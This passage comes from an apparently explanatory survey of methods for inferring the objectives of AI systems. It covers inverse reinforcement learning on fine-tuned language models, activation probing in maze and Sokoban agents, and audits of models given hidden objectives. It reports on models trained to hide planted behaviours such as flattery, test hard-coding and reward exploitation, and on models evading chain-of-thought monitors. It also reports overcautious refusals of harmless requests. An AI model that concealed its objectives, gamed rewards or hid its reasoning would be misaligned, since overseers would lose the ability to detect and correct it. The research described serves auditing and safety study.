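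The implied reward equals the training reward only if training reached its optimum. Suppose the training reward was 1 for A and 0 for the other answers. The best policy would then give A more than 99.9% of the time. If training stopped when A had reached 60%, the formula would give A an implied reward only 0.11 to 0.22 higher than the others. It would also rank D above C and C above B, although all three had the same training reward. The implied reward would differ from the training reward because training was unfinished, so the difference would not show that the model has a goal of its own.

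The formula also misses whatever fine-tuning left unchanged. Suppose a mouse turned right 9 times in 10 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with the cheese on the right did not affect what it does when the cheese is on the left. In levels with the cheese on the left, the implied reward is the same for both turns, yet the mouse still turns right 9 times in 10. Similarly, a language model could have an objective from pretraining that does not appear in its implied reward.

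### Reconstructing a known reward

Using the formula directly requires the probability of each answer under both models, but companies often provide only the text. The formula also gives each answer a number but does not explain why the answer received it. Several groups have therefore fitted a separate reward function to samples of text. They start with a model trained on a known reward so they can check the result.

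In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to infer the rewards of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both models had been trained to write less toxic text, with fewer insults and threats, for example. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent a text. The fitting procedure chose weights to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for pairs scored in the wrong order.

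The researchers fitted the rewards on 1,500 sentences and tested them on 500 others. The rewards classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the reward used to train the models. This is suspicious because a faithful copy of the training reward would also copy its mistakes. The fitting compared sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the rewards could have picked up toxicity from the sorting, regardless of what the models had learned.

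Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF with the original reward | After RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the original. This is weak evidence for the larger model, since the original reward had barely reduced its toxicity.

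Many rewards fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that classified toxicity well. Some of these gave toxic sentences large negative scores, while others gave non-toxic sentences large positive ones. They regard this variety as a strength, because developers can pick the reward that suits their purpose. It does not help an auditor identify an existing model's objective, since the auditor's preference among the rewards is not evidence about the model.

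In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards, as in the Bayesian method described earlier. For each prompt, they compare an answer from the fine-tuned model with one from the baseline model. They assume that the fine-tuned model's answer is preferred with the probability that a Boltzmann policy with a fixed β would choose it over the baseline's. Each weight in the reward starts with a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0, and the evidence shifts and narrows it. This is closer to a study of the model's behaviour because the pairs come from the two models rather than from a list of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

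The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the largest model, the average inferred reward was higher for the fine-tuned model's answer in 77% of pairs when the training reward was a toxicity classifier, and in 73% when it was a model of helpfulness.

Bou and colleagues split their data into five batches and used the distribution from each batch as the starting point for the next. On a model with a billion parameters, the final distribution was far narrower than one from a single round of fitting, although the two were about equally accurate (75% and 76%). They take this as evidence that less ambiguity remains. But Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the data comes in one batch or five, so splitting the data cannot reduce ambiguity by itself. The narrowing probably reflects additional data or additional fitting. A narrow distribution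 can also be centred on the wrong reward, for instance if the real one isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. Bou and colleagues assume that it is, and acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive.

An auditor can still use the distribution to see where not to trust the result. When irrelevant keywords were inserted into some prompts, the uncertainty of the reward identified the affected answers much better than a toxicity classifier did. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with how unusual an answer was compared with the fitting data. Much of that correlation is built into the method, because the reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, so extreme feature values automatically make the total more uncertain.

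Retraining a model on the inferred reward was a harder test, because a model in training produces answers unlike those used to fit the reward. A model trained on the reward from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later batches wrote coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward. Gleave and colleagues also found, with simulated movement, that a reward can fit the demonstrations and still teach a new learner the wrong behavior.

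### Treating disagreement as error

The inferred reward may rank some pairs of answers in the wrong order or score them almost equally. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, call these pairs failures and give them extra weight. They add a second, corrective reward to the first and train it only on the failures, requiring the preferred answer to score higher by a larger margin. One version of the method identifies failures by small or negative differences in reward. Another counts any answer whose score contradicts its toxicity label as a failure.

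They fitted rewards to 20,000 pairs for each of four small language models. The table gives the results of a maximum-entropy method for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The middle column is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one. The last column is a STARC-type distance between the inferred reward and the training reward, where 0 means the same preferences and 2 means opposite ones.

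| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Correcting contradictions with the labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Correcting small differences | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that ranked answers best was further from the training reward than the standard method. Patel and colleagues write that it had the lowest distance, but their results table contradicts this. The distance was probably greater because some answers are about equally toxic, and forcing a clear winner distorts their scores. The method was still useful in practice. A model trained on a failure-aware reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the original.

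Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements leave fewer possible rewards, but the requirements may exclude the correct one. Suppose an observer correctly infers that the mouse is trying to reach the right end, then checks this against labels that mark each level as a success if the mouse found the cheese. When the cheese is on the left, "right end" contradicts the labels. The version that uses labels would treat this mismatch as an error and push the inferred reward towards "cheese", removing the evidence that the mouse had learned something else.

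### Breaking a reward into parts

An inferred reward that is itself a neural network still has to be interpreted. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward and then divide it into features. They start from the same formula as Rafailov and colleagues, but need only samples of text. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the fine-tuned model with four from the baseline model and train a network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer. For two candidates i and j, the odds that i is that answer are

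[π(i) / π_ref(i)] / [π(j) / π_ref(j)].

In the example with four answers, A became three times as likely and B a third as likely. If both appear in the mixture, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. A network that learns these odds has learned the implied reward, apart from its scale and the term for the prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original fine-tuned models. GPT-4 picked the new models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

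The researchers divide the reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They can then read off how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Next, they take a small set of answers known to earn a high reward without being good, and look for features that contribute unusually heavily to the reward for those answers. In a reward model that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, which represented padding, restatement, needless caveats and elaborate wording. In one that favoured caution, they found 19, including some that represented stock phrases of refusal. Penalising features of this kind during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

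This repair is useful, but the language model had done what its training reward favoured. The fault was in the reward model, as it was in the sensor that registered a sponge as cheese. The method also requires examples of the fault, which Beigi and colleagues estimate at about 100 to 500, so it is less suited to problems that nobody has noticed.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a reward in words without needing such examples. Their program, Obj-Disco, builds a list of objectives one at a time:

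1. It finds prompts where the current list predicts the training reward worst.
2. A language model reads answers to these prompts from successive stages of training and proposes objectives that might explain the change, such as "be more concise".
3. Another language model scores answers on each proposal, and the program selects the one that most improves the prediction of the training reward.
4. The program keeps this objective if several judges score it consistently and it follows a regular trend during training.

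Chen and colleagues trained new models on the resulting lists. These models earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly. This percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If an untrained model already earned 80% as much, reaching 90% would be only half the improvement that direct training achieves.

A case study applied the program to a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, the program listed an undesirable objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A language model that was simply asked to suggest objectives from a random sample never listed one. People had trouble connecting the objectives to behaviour. Given sample answers and four possible objectives, they picked the right one 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

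Obj-Disco looks for objectives that predict the training reward's scores. If the mouse ran right when the cheese was on the left, the training reward would still score reaching the cheese more highly, so Obj-Disco would still list cheese as an objective. The program can therefore reveal that a training reward differs from what its designers intended, but it is not designed to show that a model pursues something other than its training reward.

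### What agreement leaves untested

These five studies mostly judge success by agreement with a known reward. Such agreement does not show that a method can detect a language model whose objective differs from its training reward, because a program that ignored the model and returned the training reward would agree perfectly without ever detecting such a model.

Imperfect agreement is also hard to interpret. The lowest correlation that Beigi and colleagues report, 0.81, could mean that the language model learned that reward less faithfully than the others, or that their method recovered it less accurately. They trained a second model on the recovered reward, which tests whether that reward reproduces the first model's behaviour. The two models were least alike in this same case, which fits either explanation.

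The choice of prompts also limits the evidence. In their detoxification experiments, Bou and colleagues and Patel and colleagues collected the pairs using prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so the pairs don't show how the language model behaves on other kinds of prompts. Patel and colleagues later scored unfamiliar comments with the inferred reward, which tested the reward on new text but did not test the language model on new prompts.

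A better test would use a model known to have an objective different from its training reward, and prompts on which the two lead to different answers. Researchers can create such a model by deliberately giving it a hidden objective. The inference method should detect a difference in this model and none in an ordinary model trained to its optimum. None of these five studies ran that test.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

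A language model can also answer questions about what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can account for a model's choices across many scenarios. No utility function can exactly fit a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper finds that more capable models make more coherent choices, and argues that they are developing value systems of their own.

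This approach needs neither a reference model nor a known training reward, so it could detect preferences acquired in pretraining that the implied reward leaves out. Its weakness is that a model's stated choices may not match its behavior. If the mouse could answer questions, it might say every time that it prefers cheese to the right end, and still run right. Coherent answers are evidence that a model answers consistently. An observer could check whether the same values guide the model during a task by using the utilities to predict what it does.

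Stated preferences may also shift with the wording of the question. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence. They used a model from psychology of how people choose polite words. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately rates it from 1 to 5 stars and must choose among eight replies, such as "not amazing". The psychological model gives each reply a probability proportional to

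exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression]).

This is a Boltzmann policy, with α in the role of β. "Information" measures how well the reply conveys the true rating, and "kindness" measures how high a rating the listener will infer. "Impression" measures how well the reply presents the speaker as having a chosen balance φ, from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative). The researchers inferred φ and the three weights from the replies of models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in early 2025.

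Without special instructions, models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not. Instructions to be informative or kind changed φ much more in models than in people, whose φ was 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind. The fitted values predicted held-out replies with about half the error of randomly chosen values, so they captured a real pattern in the models' choices, though random values are easy to beat.

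This result shows that the inferred weights describe a model together with its instructions. It does not show that preferences change when the same question is reworded, because an instruction to be kind is supposed to change the reply. Murthy and colleagues shuffled the order of the replies and averaged over three ways of framing the scenario, which removes some accidental effects of wording. A good check on fitted utilities more generally would be whether they predict the model's choices when someone rewords the questions without changing their meaning.

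Murthy and colleagues also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, through fine-tuning. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback data that emphasised truthfulness led to a higher weight on information than data that emphasised harmlessness, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the data. When both models trained on the same data with the same reward model, Qwen ended with a higher weight on information than Llama.

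The formula for the best policy implies that two models that behave differently before fine-tuning will also behave differently afterward, even if both reach the optimum of the same reward. A difference in their fitted weights therefore doesn't by itself show that one of them failed to learn its training reward. The fitted weights describe everything that shapes a model's replies, including what it learned in pretraining, whereas the implied reward describes only what fine-tuning changed.

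## Looking for the objective inside the network

The mouse's turns at the fork are equally consistent with a stored instruction and with several kinds of search. A researcher can try to tell these mechanisms apart by reading and changing the numbers inside the mouse's network, but needs a standard for deciding whether any of those numbers count as an objective.

### Decoding, editing and new situations

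A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. To find out what they contain, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activations, such as which side the cheese is on. If the probe is accurate on new levels, the activations contain that fact.

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. A mouse with a stored instruction to turn right still receives a picture of the level, so its activations may contain the position of the cheese even though this never affects its turn. A probe can also miss a belief that determines what the network does. One mouse always believes the cheese is on the right and turns accordingly, but because this belief never varies, a probe trained to predict where the cheese really is would learn nothing from it.

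A claim to have found an internal objective should therefore pass three tests:

1. Researchers can decode a representation of what the agent is after.
2. When they alter the representation, the agent's behaviour changes as the claimed objective predicts.
3. The predictions also hold in situations unlike those in which the researchers found the representation.

Editing their beliefs can distinguish mice that behave identically. Suppose a researcher could overwrite one belief at a time in each of the four mice described earlier. Ignoring random errors, the mice would turn as follows.

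| Inside the mouse | New belief: "cheese is at the left end" | New belief: "cheese is at the right end" | New belief: "a left turn leads to the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instruction to turn right | Right | Right | Right |
| Search for the right end | Right | Right | Left |
| Search for cheese | Left | Right | Left |
| Search for a way to avoid cheese | Right | Left | Left |

No two rows are the same, so these three edits identify the mechanism. But they require the researcher to know what each signal means, which is the translation problem again.

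The third test guards against mistaking a change in the mouse's next turn for a change in its goal. Every mouse probably has some signal that means "turn left next". At the fork, switching it on would send any of the four to the left end, which could look like giving the mouse a new goal of reaching that end. In a maze where the way to the left end begins with a right turn, the same edit would send the mouse the wrong way.

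### A value estimate that the agent does not follow

An obvious place to look for an objective is a part of the network that estimates value. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have such a part, called the critic, which predicts the return from the current situation. Another part, the actor, chooses actions. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's predictions.

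Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from CoinRun, the game in which the coin always lay against the end wall during training. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have concluded that the goal was to be at the wall.

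The agent's behaviour contradicted this when the wall was passable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right, as it did every time it got there. In training, the wall had always stopped the agent, so moving right and getting to the wall had never conflicted. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies because they have different inductive biases.

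The critic's estimate is as easy to decode as anything in a network, but its prediction was still wrong in a new situation. This result does not apply to every agent with a value estimate. For example, a mouse trained by Q-learning chooses its turn by comparing two stored values, so swapping them would reverse its usual turn.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. About halfway through its network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 channels, the researchers saw high values at the position of the cheese.

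To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The replacement changed that move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry other information as well.

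The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each move towards the chosen square was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11. This difference compounds with each step, so the chance of ten such moves in a row is about 1.3% in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track cheese.

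These channels seem to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, and an agent that avoided cheese would need the same belief. The evidence for a goal is that the agent moved towards the edited position rather than away from it. A second kind of edit also points to a belief. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, often as if it could not see it. Adding the vector had no effect, whereas adding a signal for how much the agent wants cheese would presumably have made it keener.

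The results pass the first two tests for the modest claim that cheese attracts this agent, but only partly pass the third. The edits worked in many newly generated mazes, but less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the corner. The corner evidently still attracted the agent, and the researchers could adjust this attraction separately. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent further towards the corner, although subtracting the vector did not keep the agent away.

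### A plan and what it is for

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent built without a planning method or a model of the game.

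The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board, so the activations already encoded much of the agent's future route. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first planned a route that was blocked and then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans decoded from its activations became more accurate.

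Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in levels that had a short and a long solution. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. Edits meant to send a box the long way succeeded in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

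*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Individual channels represent moves in one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

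Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The most effective edits, at 99.7%, were to channels that hold only the agent's next action, so an edit's high success rate is weak evidence that the edited signal is a goal.

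Bush and colleagues' edits are strong evidence that the agent forms a plan, but weaker evidence about what the plan is for. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed its route but not its destination. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe is better evidence of a goal, because the network extends paths from target squares in particular. A more direct test would make the network treat an ordinary square as a target and check whether it plans to push a box there.

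Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, with an internal value function that differs from its training reward. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the agent's path channels do not reflect a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path tends to join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who saw only its ordinary behaviour might well wrongly infer that the values it uses to choose a path penalise each extra step.

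This seems a fair example of a search with its own criterion, as the definition of a mesa-optimiser requires. It is also a favourable case because the task has an obvious destination and the network's grids line up with the board, so researchers know where to look.

### Language models with planted secrets

Nobody has a list of the objectives a language model might have, but researchers can still test their methods for finding objectives by planting one in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

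People who know the answer cannot play such a game again, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the investigator. Its 56 target models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. All were also trained not to confess. The investigator studied each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

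| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the model's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

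The three best tools work from outside the network. Tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, which also penalised confessions directly, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

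Part of the problem was that the investigator struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, one tool identified activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering models to make them more honest did harm because they then often admitted to faults they did not have. A confession produced this way is therefore poor evidence unless something else confirms it.

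One of the more successful internal tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The oracle identified what the model had been trained on by reading the difference that fine-tuning made to the model's activations on a harmless prompt. One kind of model in AuditBench was sceptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts, conversation with an activation oracle in 14, and the best tools from outside the network in 15.

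An investigator can pass these audits by naming a planted behaviour without identifying the objective behind it. Correctly guessing that a model flatters everyone, for example, does not show whether its objective is to win approval or it just has a habit of flattery. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network, whereas an objective that develops in ordinary training could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models' behaviour, likewise finds it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

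### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text should have to pass the same tests as other evidence, even though it looks like the easiest evidence to use because it sometimes mentions goals or graders outright. Suppose the mouse wrote "the cheese is on the right, so I will turn right" in every level. If a researcher changed the sentence to say that the cheese was on the left, and the mouse still turned right, the sentence would be describing the turn rather than helping to cause it.

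Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to work through the steps in the text. Fewer tasks now meet this condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

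The finding mainly affects cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't mention what a grader would reward. That omission is now weaker evidence, because the model may have considered the grader in its activations instead. A mention is still worth following up. A schemer's initial reasoning, which Carlsmith supposed would take very few steps, might not appear in the text at all.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, and monitoring can fail if any one of them is not met. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that readable reasoning is lucky rather than inevitable. Developers might penalise suspicious reasoning and so teach a model to hide it, or they might accidentally let the grader see the reasoning. Even without such mistakes, training that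 changes the answers can change the reasoning too, because the same network writes both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Many tendencies instead of one goal

All these searches assume that the objective can be found inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, for reasons beyond their objections to measuring goals from behaviour. Two networks could pursue cheese by entirely different means, so a pattern that marks the goal in one might mean nothing in the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese while its network represents only "something yellow". And an agent may not need to represent its goal at all. Here Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by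 El-Gaby and colleagues, in which the brains of real mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against a universal goal detector, but much weaker evidence against carefully studying a single network's activations, the method that produced the maze and Sokoban results. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same path-extending connections in four other networks they trained separately, so similar training can produce similar mechanisms.

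The yellow mouse case is a weaker objection than it seems. If the network represents only "something yellow", then its internal objective is yellow things, and putting a yellow sponge in the maze will show that this differs from the training objective.

The possibility that a network has many tendencies, each active in certain conditions, is harder to answer. Mini and colleagues interpret their own results this way, describing the agent's goals as context-dependent and its representations of them as redundant and spread out. A variation on the mouse example shows how this would affect a search for a single reward. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese in every level but is attracted to it only when it is nearby. The pull of the right end adds ln 9 to the log odds of a right turn. Nearby cheese adds ln 27 to the log odds of a turn toward it, and distant cheese adds nothing.

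| Level | Probability of a right turn |
|---|---|
| Cheese on the right, near | 99.6% |
| Cheese on the left, near | 25% |
| Cheese on the left, far | 90% |

No fixed weights for "cheese" and "right end" can produce all three rows, because the last two differ only in distance. A reward with separate weights for near and far cheese fits all three exactly. An observer can always fit a single reward by adding features in this way, since every policy fits some reward. How useful that reward is depends on how many features it needs. Three features that predicted the mouse's turns in hundreds of new mazes would be a useful description of its goal, even if no single part of its network held all three. If every new kind of maze required another feature, the list would only record what the mouse had done.
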